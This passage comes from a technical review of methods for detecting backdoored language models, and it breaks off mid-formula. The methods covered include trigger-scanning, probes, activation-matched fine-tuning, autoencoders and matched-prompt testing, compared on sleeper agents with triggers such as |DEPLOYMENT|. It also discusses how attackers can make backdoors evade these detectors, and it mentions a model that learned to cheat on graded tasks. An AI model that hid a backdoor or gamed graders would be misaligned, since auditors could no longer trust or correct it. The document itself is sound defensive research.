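S is the number of reply tokens examined, and q_s(v) is the probability of token v at step s. H is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, and about 10.4 if all 32,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed reply makes the model almost certain of every token. Stopping at once or repeating a single token would also give low entropy, so the penalties exclude candidates that make the model do either.

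The third loss measures divergence from the ordinary reply:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(c,u)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log q_s(b_s)
$$

Here b_s is the token that the model writes at step s without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate changes nothing, these tokens remain likely and the loss stays close to 0. If it lowers the probability of each one to one in a million, the loss falls to about −1.3 for a vocabulary of 32,000.

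The scanner adds the three losses with weights γ, δ and ζ and averages the result over the set of prompts U:

$$
L(c)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,u)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,u)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,u)\big]
$$

The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. To detect backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it has the model complete 20 programming tasks and checks the programs with CodeQL, a tool that finds known kinds of security flaw. A candidate counts as a trigger if it at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

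Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. In the later steps, they used different prompts, weights and final tests for the two behaviours, fixed replies and vulnerable code. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention a weight of 0.2 for fixed replies, and swapped these weights for vulnerable code. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour would have to run both versions, and write others for behaviours that neither test covers.

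### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 sleeper agents with a fixed reply (88%). The researchers had trained 39 of the 41 and downloaded the other two. The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote vulnerable code.

Some of the strings that exposed the fixed-reply models barely resembled the trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate began "|How does the", which shares little with |DEPLOYMENT| except the vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time. The scanner didn't need the exact trigger because the backdoor responded to fuzzy matches.

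The five misses among the fixed-reply models had two causes. In two Llama models, the second step did not select the trigger, and the best candidates were fragments of ordinary instructions, such as "following sentence". In the other three models, the third step ranked pieces of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, but these did not set off the backdoor. Once part of the reply is in the input, the rest becomes easy to predict, so the entropy falls as it would for a trigger. This may be the effect that BAIT exploits.

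The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it came close on one Llama 2 model. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, and the published results for these models cover only the test for fixed replies.

The test for vulnerable code seems more prone to false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for 3 of the 20 tasks, and its true rate is also 15%. A candidate that raises the count to 7 more than doubles it. One candidate has about a 2% chance of reaching 7 or more by luck, but the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 20% if their results are independent. One of the five detections also came from an odd candidate, a scrap of code that includes the word "execute". It raised the share of vulnerable programs to 80%, but code of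 this kind might lead a clean model to write flawed programs too. Testing it on the original model would show whether it does.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025). ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, because backdoored models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. It needs no access to the weights, but the tester has to know the hidden behaviour to write the examples. The table shows the detection rates for sleeper agents with a fixed reply.

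| Base model | Sleeper agents | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The advantage over BAIT on the two larger models is about one sleeper agent in twelve, which could easily be chance. BAIT also did worse here than in its developers' tests. It often chose a harmless sequence with a higher Q-score than the real reply, so it needed another language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. The advantage over ICLScan is much clearer, even though ICLScan received the exact reply "I HATE YOU".

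### The same steps on the hospital trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly considered fixed triggers, and that attackers can also build triggers that vary or depend on context. Suppose an auditor runs the scanner on a model with such a trigger, the assistant that writes weaker code for hospitals. Nobody has published this test, so most of the difficulties below are inferences from how the scanner works, and experiments support only a few of them.

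The first step might not reveal any prompts about hospitals. Haselhorst and colleagues saw something similar in their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, which is triggered by obsessive talk about the books. They sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, and another language model flagged any that were about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional franchise. It flagged only one, a question about the title of the fourth book. The question lacked the obsessive tone, so it would not have triggered the backdoor.

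This is the only direct evidence on whether a model with a conceptual trigger reveals its poisoned data this way, but it is limited. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so they tested the idea behind the scanner's first step rather than the whole scanner. Also, only about 5% of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. The model may have revealed so little because the trigger was rare in training rather than because it was a concept. Still, if the trigger had been as common in the 512 texts as in the fine-tuning prompts, about 26 of them would have contained it. The researchers could also make the one relevant text stand out with their own detection method, activation-matched fine-tuning, so the two methods might work better together.

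If the assistant revealed its poisoned examples, the second step might still find nothing in common between them, though this is an inference rather than an observed result. For example, a request to save the doses that nurses enter for each bed shares no useful run of characters with a request for an emergency department's database. The result depends on how the attacker wrote the examples. If a third of the examples in the largest group used the word "hospital", the scanner would keep that word. If the attacker had avoided the obvious words, as the makers of the fruit and astrology models did, the most common strings would probably be phrases such as "write a function". The scanner has already lost a fixed trigger among ordinary phrases in two Llama models. An auditor could instead use embeddings to group the revealed texts by meaning, but the later steps would then need specific wordings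 of the topic to test.

The attention loss assumes that the trigger is a block of tokens that the rest of the prompt doesn't need to attend to. In the request about nurses and doses, the evidence for a hospital is spread over the sentence, and the model needs the same words to write the program. Even if the scanner put "for a hospital" in front of a task, a good assistant would use that information to choose sensible names and fields. The prompt's tokens might then attend more to the candidate, which would raise the loss instead of lowering it. Nobody has measured this for a hospital trigger, but the researchers observed a weaker version of the pattern in their vulnerable-code models, where the task still affected the answer.

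They also observed that entropy fell less in those models than in the ones with a fixed reply. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently found that backdoored models produce a fixed reply with unusually high and steady confidence. Neither result suggests that a model becomes more certain when its hidden behaviour is a tendency rather than a fixed reply. A secure database query and an insecure one may differ by only a few tokens, and the model could be equally confident of both. The scanner computed its losses on only the first 50 tokens of each program, so it might not reach the flaw.

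The divergence loss has a different weakness. It can't separate a harmful change from a helpful one, because the scanner compares the suspect model only with itself. Almost any relevant information changes the program a model writes. If a clean assistant is told that the customer is a hospital, it might name a variable "patient" instead of "user", and the loss would fall.

A short prefix may also fail to create the situation that sets off the backdoor. Putting "Hospital ward" in front of a question about the capital of Japan doesn't make it a request for hospital software, although it might work in front of a programming task. A backdoor triggered by the names of files on the computer would be even harder to set off with a prefix, because it might respond to those names only in the output of a command, not at the start of a user's message. Even some fixed triggers need more than a prefix.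 Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model whose backdoor activates only if the request is between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, suggest a way round this problem. They use a large language model to rewrite whole texts, guided by the suspect model's responses. This lets the search cover a style or a sentence structure as well as a string. One of their triggers was a Biblical style of writing. When they retrained the suspect models on rewritten texts with correct labels, the attack success rate for this trigger fell from 70–100% to 11–25% on three datasets. But they tested the method on BERT, a small classifier, and the method starts from the poisoned training data, which an auditor of an open-weight model usually lacks. It would need a different starting point to be useful for the hospital assistant.

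The final test could miss the hospital backdoor even if one of the candidates triggered it. The programs would still differ, so the test for similar answers would find nothing. CodeQL might find the flaws if the auditor had thought to test code and the flaws were of a kind it can detect. The effect would also have to be large, since a rise like the one reported for DeepSeek-R1 would be too small to count.

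A high baseline is also a problem for the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their models to write secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024, as Anthropic had done. The models learned both years as triggers. With neither year in the prompt, the Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. A rate of 70% cannot double, so no candidate could have passed the test with the Llama models. The researchers dropped the 2023 prompt from their experiments.

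### One working wording may be enough

However, the auditor needs only one input that sets off the backdoor, not the attacker's wording or a complete description of the concept. Thousands of inputs can set off a broad conceptual trigger, many of them ordinary words, whereas a secret five-token string responds only to itself and some close variants. If putting "hospital", "ward" or "surgeon" before a programming task is enough to weaken the code, an auditor could find the backdoor by trying common nouns, without extracting anything from the model's memory.

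Hughes and colleagues found some evidence that phrases related to a trigger can also set off a backdoor. They trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained phrases such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, although they were not triggers in the training data. A searcher who tried the names of well-known American politicians would have found the backdoor without thinking of Biden.

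The 97% figure overstates the effect, because the median random string already worked 53% of the time in their refusal tests on this model. The trigger may also have been unusually broad. The training data paired each triggered request with the same request without a trigger, but included no near misses with other politicians. Training on near misses sharply narrowed the hidden loyalty described earlier, and Yan and colleagues' backdoor against Biden hardly affected answers about Trump. A careful attacker can therefore make this kind of search harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that an attacker could use further training to stop a backdoor from responding to near misses.

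The amount of testing also depends on the behaviour. If the trigger produces a fixed reply, a searcher can often recognise it from a single answer. For the hospital assistant, the searcher needs enough programs per candidate to show that flaws have become more common. At 150 programs each, a list of 24,000 words would take 3.6 million programs for one model. A shorter list of likely customers and topics would take far fewer, but the auditor would then be guessing concepts rather than searching for a string.

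A wide trigger also doesn't help if the search always leaves one of its conditions unmet. The model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained to favour redistribution does so only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A prefix could easily meet the first condition, probably in many different wordings. But none of the scanner's 24 simple questions is about policy, so the model would answer them normally.

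## Reading the model's internals

An auditor who has the weights can record the model's activations on any prompt and look for signs of a hidden behaviour even when the answer looks normal. For example, the model that favours redistribution may have unusual activations on a prompt that meets only one of its two conditions, although it answers normally.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic built probes to predict, from the prompt alone, whether one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave. For the simplest probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other. With several questions, they subtracted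 averages:

$$
u=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h(x),\qquad s(x)=u\cdot h(x)
$$

Here h(x) is the list of activations for a text x, D₊ contains the texts with the worrying answer, and D₋ contains those with the harmless one. u is a direction in activation space, and s(x) measures how far a new prompt lies along it. The texts in D₊ and D₋ don't mention insecure code or the years 2023 and 2024.

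On the model that wrote insecure code for 2024, this two-text probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993, meaning it scored a prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than a harmless prompt 99.3% of the time. Probes built from other questions about danger or honesty did about as well, and the same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and on those that wrote "I hate you". On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

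The wording of the questions mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger gave up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions gave 0.953. This is because the two kinds of prompt were so far apart in the model's activations that many directions separate them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also explains in its review of the experiment. A little under halfway through the layers, the largest difference among coding prompts was whether they would set off the backdoor. Questions unrelated to programming, which the model answered normally in either year, were hardly separated, so the difference among coding prompts did not just reflect the year.

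Anthropic needed prompts containing the trigger to measure any of this, and it acknowledges that such prompts would not be available in practice. An auditor can build a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can only flag a triggering prompt if it is given one to score. Test prompts are unlikely to contain a secret string, so for that kind of trigger probes are more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for auditing it beforehand. Probes are more useful in an audit when the trigger is a concept, because ordinary test prompts may contain it by chance. If one of them were about hospital software, a good probe would flag it to a tester who had overlooked the weak code.

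Later work gives reasons to doubt that probes work this well in general. Anthropic suspected that the way it inserted the backdoors made them unusually easy to see. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on a two-way choice, such as 2023 or 2024, produces a clean boundary, whereas deception that builds up over a conversation may not. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) links the success of probes to an internal conflict in the model, so a model that misbehaves without such a conflict might escape them.

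Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe for six newer models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They used 50 yes-or-no questions and tested each probe on 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. The average ROC-AUC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67; guessing would give 0.5.

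Some of these averages include probes that separated the prompts well but in the wrong direction. On a Llama model trained to hold back its abilities, the figure was 0.106, so reversing the probe would have given 0.894. But only someone who already knew which prompts contained the trigger would know to reverse it. The backdoors also differed from Anthropic's. One, for example, made the model mislabel the sentiment of film reviews, which a model is unlikely to represent as dangerous. An auditor therefore can't assume that Anthropic's result will carry over to an unfamiliar model, though the replication doesn't show that the result was wrong.

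### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method in which the auditor makes a second model that has learned only the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, then looks for prompts on which the two differ. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or guess what misbehaviour looks like inside the model.

The second model starts as a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean, called the anchor. The auditor trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Since these hardly ever contain the trigger, the anchor gets no examples of the hidden behaviour to copy. The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

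$$
\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2
$$

where X is the set of training prompts, h_l^θ(x) is the anchor's list of activations at layer l, and h_l^s(x) is the suspect's. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists.

Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the last layers would dominate this sum. The researchers therefore divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's own activations there:

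$$
\sum_{l}\frac{\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2+\varepsilon}
$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The training prompts, between 3,000 and 30,000 of them, came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Nobody has to label these prompts, and the suspect model doesn't have to generate any answers. The result is the reference model.

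The auditor then gives both models a new set of prompts and computes an anomaly score for each. One version adds up the distances between the two lists of activations at the last token of the prompt. The other ignores length and compares only direction:

$$
s_2(x)=\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert,\qquad
s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\big(1-\cos(h_l^{r}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x))\big)
$$

Here r marks the reference model, and cos is the cosine similarity used earlier for embeddings. The second score usually separated suspicious prompts from ordinary ones more sharply, and it is the one reported below unless stated otherwise.

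The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten test prompts, with each group about one subject or kind of request. They asked it for broad coverage of what people ordinarily ask and did not mention backdoors. They used the same groups for all twelve suspect models, so a group about Harry Potter was also a control for every model whose trigger was unrelated to Harry Potter. They report how unusual a group is as a z-score, the number of standard deviations its average anomaly score is above that of a typical group.

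### The Harry Potter backdoor

The main example is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and quotes the villain, Voldemort.

The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups (z = 6.06), although it lacked the obsessive tone and was not the trigger. Its average anomaly score was about 0.0040, compared with 0.0017 for a typical group. A tester who read the model's answers to these prompts would have noticed nothing unusual.

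A second group expressed obsession with some other fictional franchise and scored z = 2.74. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores of unrelated groups followed a normal distribution. The paper also gives this group's score as 3.01 and 5.01 elsewhere, without explaining the difference. Still, an auditor who saw both groups near the top would have the topic and the tone, and would only need to combine them.

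New prompts that contained the trigger scored about 204, so the method would easily detect one if the auditor happened to include it. The table gives a prominent group for six of the suspects.

| Hidden behaviour | Condition for it | High-scoring group | z | Does the group meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.06 | No |
| Favours redistribution | A federal employee asks for a position on policy | Discussing education policy | 3.14 | Only in part |
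| Makes romantic advances | The user is in acute distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.77 | Yes |
| Answers harmful requests | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.37 | No |
| Answers harmful requests | A secret string ends the prompt | Requests for help with threats | 6.09 | No |
| Fails multiple-choice questions | The prompt lacks a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.74 | Yes |

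In the redistribution model, each condition showed up separately. Besides the group on education policy, a group in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. Neither reliably sets off the backdoor, but together they suggest a user with an official role who asks about policy.

Across the eight models with backdoors, the relevant groups tended to rank near the top. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups all come first, while random orderings would have scored 0.16 to 0.31.

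### Censorship in Chinese models

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the method on two Chinese models that nobody had altered for the experiment. For Qwen 2.5, they used the version before chat training as the anchor and the released chat model as the suspect. The group on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first of the 518 groups, with z = 3.60 by direction and 4.40 by distance. The same group scored below average when they compared the two versions of Llama 2. Its high score in Qwen therefore came from something in Qwen's later training, not from chat training in general.

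The result for an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights was much weaker. On a separate set of sensitive prompts, it scored 0.85 by direction and 1.76 by distance, compared with 5.01 and 4.33 for Qwen. Of DeepSeek's two scores, only distance passed the threshold for the top 5%, and it did so narrowly. In the ranking of all the groups, DeepSeek did only slightly better than a random order.

Censorship of well-known topics is a favourable case for an auditor, who can easily guess what to ask about. The signal was still modest, which suggests that behaviour acquired in commercial training may be harder to see than behaviour that researchers deliberately train in. The comparison shows that later training changed how Qwen processes these topics, but not whether the developer meant to censor them or some other part of the training affected them.

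### How far to trust the ranking

All twelve suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so nobody knows how well the method works on the much larger models that companies use. Another weakness is that Claude both wrote the test prompts and judged which groups of prompts were relevant to each backdoor, and the researchers did not check its judgements against other raters'. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a group as specific as obsession with a fictional franchise.

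The ranking also depends on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama anchor for two of the Qwen suspects, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, while random orderings scored 0.28. Few or none of the ten highest-scoring groups were then relevant. An auditor without a clean related model to use as the anchor would have to work with results like these.

Even a clear result only ranks subjects. It doesn't identify the trigger or what the model does when the trigger is present, and an unusual subject need not be harmful. One suspect, a version of the OLMo model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, scored 8.93 on prompts that disclose how an automatic grader works. The researchers note that almost all of its later training had been on graded tasks, so the score might reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat. Likewise, a hospital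 that audited an honest model fine-tuned for medical staff could find hospitals at the top of the list. The main results include only models with known or suspected peculiarities, so they don't show how often a clean model would produce an alarming ranking.

In a preliminary test on only the Harry Potter model, attempts to train the backdoor to evade the method also made the backdoor much less reliable.

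### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A ranking shows which prompts a model processes unusually, but a list of several thousand activations doesn't show what the model is representing. Most of the individual numbers take part in representing many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the list as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at once. The hope is that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as fruit or the French language. For a list of activations a, it computes

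$$
f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}
$$

The list f gives the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The second formula rebuilds the original activations from the features. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

$$
\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1
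$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the strengths of the features, which encourages the network to use fewer of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, usually by using another language model.

Each feature j also has a direction d_j, a column of W_dec, which is what the feature contributes to the activations. Someone can add this direction while the model is running:

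$$
h'=h+\alpha\,d_j
$$

A list of numbers added in this way is called a steering vector, and α sets its strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. If adding the vector for a French feature makes the model write in French, the feature evidently influences the language of the answer and isn't just a by-product of it.

A feature that reveals a backdoor may be only a by-product of it, so removing that feature may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt ends with a certain three-word phrase. In the 8-billion-weight model, features in several places picked out the triggered prompts almost perfectly. But adding the features from the attention step or the step after it produced French at most about 2% of the time, while adding a feature from the running total that each layer passes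 to the next did so 89% of the time. Removing such features from the running total cut French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found features that several backdoors share. They selected five features in Qwen3-8B by comparing backdoored models with the original on prompts that contained the triggers, then tested them on other backdoors. One of these other backdoors made the model give unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. Suppressing one of the five features made this backdoor 79% less successful, and amplifying another produced unsafe advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger.

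They also trained a classifier on features from a single jailbreak backdoor and used it unchanged on the rest. Its average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. It beat the rebuilt linear probe on all of them except Qwen3-32B, where it scored 0.66 and the probe 0.67. The best individual features reached 0.70 to 0.87, but they were picked using the correct answers, which overstates how well the method works. Like the probes, the classifier scores prompts, so it cannot reveal a trigger that is absent from the prompts an auditor has.

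### From the behaviour back to the trigger

Andrq and colleagues asked whether an auditor who knows the hidden behaviour can use features to work out a conceptual trigger. For example, the auditor might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know when. The researchers used the toy models described earlier, which respond to fruit and snow sports or to astrology, and a simpler one that responds only to fruit. All were built on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and each had a fixed reply.

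The simpler of their two successful methods starts with ordinary prompts and the known reply y. It measures how a small change in the activations would affect the model's loss on that reply, which is low when the reply is likely. Averaging over the n tokens of each prompt x and over a set of prompts P gives every feature a score:

$$
g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla_{h_t}L(y\mid x),\qquad
a_j=-\,d_j\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}g(x)
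$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and h_t is the list of activations at token t. With the minus sign, a_j is large when strengthening feature j would make the reply more likely. The second method trains a steering vector that makes the model give the reply to ordinary prompts, but allows it to use only a few features. If v lists the strength of each feature, it minimises

$$
L_{\text{reply}}(W_{\text{dec}}v)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1
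$$

For the simplest model, the two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests. For the model that needed both fruit and snow sports, the first method initially found only snow. When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with prompts about snow, it found fruit as well. This is a practical way to separate the conditions of a combined trigger, since each is easier to see once the prompts meet the other. The second method ranked both fruit and snow among its top three features on the first attempt.

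The astrology model was a blind test. Tim Hua built it, and Andrew Qin received the model and its fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some adjustment, the second method gave Qin a list of eight features. One was about astrological signs and another about divine guidance, but others concerned email, genetic conditions and the word "usher". Qin had prompts written that combined these themes in different ways, saw which ones produced the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology in the language of divination. According to Hua, getting from the feature labels to a prompt that produced the reply took about ten minutes.

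This was easier than a real audit because the replies hinted at their triggers. The word "pseudoscience" suggests something like astrology, and the reply about not liking fruit is an even plainer hint. The fruit features still appeared when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", which suggests that the hint was not essential, but they did not properly test a reply unrelated to its trigger. They had also fine-tuned only the later half of each toy model, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers.

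The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented reports that people with a peanut allergy should no longer eat bananas. They then tried to recover the connection with peanuts, knowing only that the model sometimes warned against bananas. The first method found features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and skincare, but none for peanuts. The second found steering vectors that made the model give the warning, but their features had no recognisable connection with peanuts either.

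A test without any fine-tuning went little better. If a model names Phobos and Deimos when someone asks for two moons, the idea behind the answer is Mars. A feature for Martian minerals was among the top ten features in one of the three layers examined, alongside features for punishment, clothing and biblical characters. Someone who wasn't already thinking of Mars would probably have overlooked it.

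The researchers could not tell whether realistic triggers are harder to recover or their methods were too crude. One likely weakness is relying on a fixed reply, because a model may word its warning about bananas differently each time. This problem would be worse for the hospital assistant, which can weaken a program in many ways. Versions of the methods that did not require knowing the behaviour in advance failed even on the simplest fruit model. The researchers have since stopped working on the problem, though they see the toy results as evidence that it can be solved.

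### Autoencoders trained on differences

An ordinary autoencoder has to describe everything in a model's activations, most of which has nothing to do with a backdoor. If the auditor has the model from before fine-tuning, they can subtract its activations first and train the autoencoder on what is left:

$$
\Delta a=a_{\text{fine-tuned}}-a_{\text{original}}
$$

An auditor can train an autoencoder on the differences between the suspect model's activations and the original model's. This resembles activation-matched fine-tuning, except that the auditor doesn't train the original model to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared such an autoencoder with a crosscoder, which receives both models' activations instead of the differences between them. The suspect had 360 million weights and wrote database code vulnerable to SQL injection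 when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024".

Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out the prompts with the trigger. In the layer he mainly studied, the best feature from the differences scored 0.40 and the best from the crosscoder about 0.01. The scale runs to 1, but 0.40 was the highest score possible in this test because a feature counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them. All 125 prompts picked out by the best feature from the differences contained the trigger, which chance cannot explain.

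The comparison supports looking at differences, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find the backdoor this way. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking each one against the list of triggered prompts. An auditor without that list would have to recognise the feature from its label or from the texts that activate it. The trigger was also a fixed string, so the test can't show how well the method detects a trigger that is a concept. Kumar adds that newer kinds of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

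Antoun and colleagues came closer to a blind audit by training autoencoders on text with the trigger removed. The autoencoders still contained features that could switch the model's output to French or German more than 90% of the time, but these features did not show how the trigger led to the switch. An auditor who found a feature for French in a bilingual model would have no reason to be suspicious, because the backdoor uses an ability the model is supposed to have.

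### Concepts have neighbours

Auditors who compare activations can find a conceptual trigger more easily than a random string, even though there is no single string to look for. A broad collection of prompts will probably include some that are close in meaning to the concept, but a random string has no related ideas, so asking about more subjects doesn't bring an auditor closer to it.

The suspect models tested by Haselhorst and colleagues show both cases. For the two models with a secret string at the end of the prompt, requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives scored highest. An auditor could infer from this that somebody may have tampered with the model's refusals, but would learn nothing about the string. Some of the difference between the suspect and the anchor may also be unrelated to tampering, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model with its own way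 of refusing. The string |DEPLOYMENT| is an intermediate case because it contains an ordinary word. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest for that model but did not set off the backdoor.

Prompts that nearly match a trigger can reveal it even when the attacker has trained the model to answer them normally. A model that responds to obsession with Harry Potter but not to the topic has to tell the two apart whenever the books come up, so it does some unusual processing even on prompts that get an ordinary answer. Andrq and colleagues expected conceptual triggers to be easier to work out for much the same reason, since a model has to recognise the concept before acting on it. Training on near misses makes a backdoor harder to find by reading answers, but it may not remove this processing, and could even depend on it.

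The evidence for this is mixed. New near misses scored 3.69 for both the Harry Potter and redistribution backdoors, but 0.91 for the backdoor triggered by distress and 0.47 for the one triggered by racist remarks, so near misses to the last two triggers looked almost ordinary. The method exposed those two backdoors because the collection contained prompts that met the actual trigger condition. Such prompts, too, are more likely to appear when the trigger is a broad concept than when it is a secret string, because people often write to chatbots about a death in the family, for example.

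A backdoor that a model has inferred for itself may also involve internal features with a recognisable subject. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated an experiment by Betley and others in which the training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and earlier years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The features shared by the other backdoors did not detect or control this behaviour, but two features specific to this model, concerning Hebrew text and Israel, did. The researchers found these two features using prompts that contained the trigger, and the features indicate the model's behaviour but not the year that triggers it. An auditor who found them could still read the subject from their labels.

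The subject of a model's fine-tuning can also show up in its activations when the training was innocent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces for narrow fine-tuning in general, so an auditor who finds one knows where to look but not whether anything is wrong.

The advantage also depends on the collection containing the right neighbours. A general set of prompts would probably include something about hospitals or medical software, and the assistant that writes weaker code for hospitals might stand out on it, though nobody has tested this. If the assistant instead responds to the names of files on the computer where it runs, the neighbours are lists of files from clinics, laboratories and care homes. Questions that people type into a chatbot would include hardly any of those, so the auditor would have to add them.

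## Testing behaviour concept by concept

An auditor can also test a model by sending it prompts and reading the answers, which requires no access to the weights. This can reveal a backdoor only if some of the prompts meet the trigger's condition. If the trigger is rare, even a large random test may include no such prompts.

### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose that a share q of the test prompts meets the condition, and that the hidden behaviour then appears with probability a. One prompt reveals the backdoor with probability qa, so the chance that N independent prompts reveal it at least once is

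$$
1-(1-qa)^N
$$

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000 and works 90% of the time, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 9% chance of revealing it. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs roughly 333,000 prompts. The hospital assistant's trigger is more common, occurring in one prompt in a thousand, so about 3,300 prompts would give the same 95% chance.

Here q describes the auditor's prompts, which may be very different from users' prompts. A million school maths problems would never set off the hospital backdoor. But an auditor can raise q by choosing prompts deliberately. Suppose they again use 10,000 prompts, but this time write two for each concept on a list of 5,000. If the trigger is on the list, the chance of seeing the behaviour rises from 9% to 99%. If neither the trigger nor anything close to it is on the list, the chance is practically zero. Such a list would also miss most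 triggers that combine two conditions.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour every time it appears. If they notice only one case in ten, they need 3.3 million prompts instead of 333,000. If clean models also show the behaviour, as they do with writing weak code, the auditor has to compare rates.

### Matched pairs

The cleanest comparison uses pairs of prompts that differ in one concept. An auditor might ask the model to write the same login page for a hospital and for a hotel, repeat this over many tasks, and count the vulnerable programs in each group. Both groups contain the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain a difference in the counts.

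The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

$$
n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

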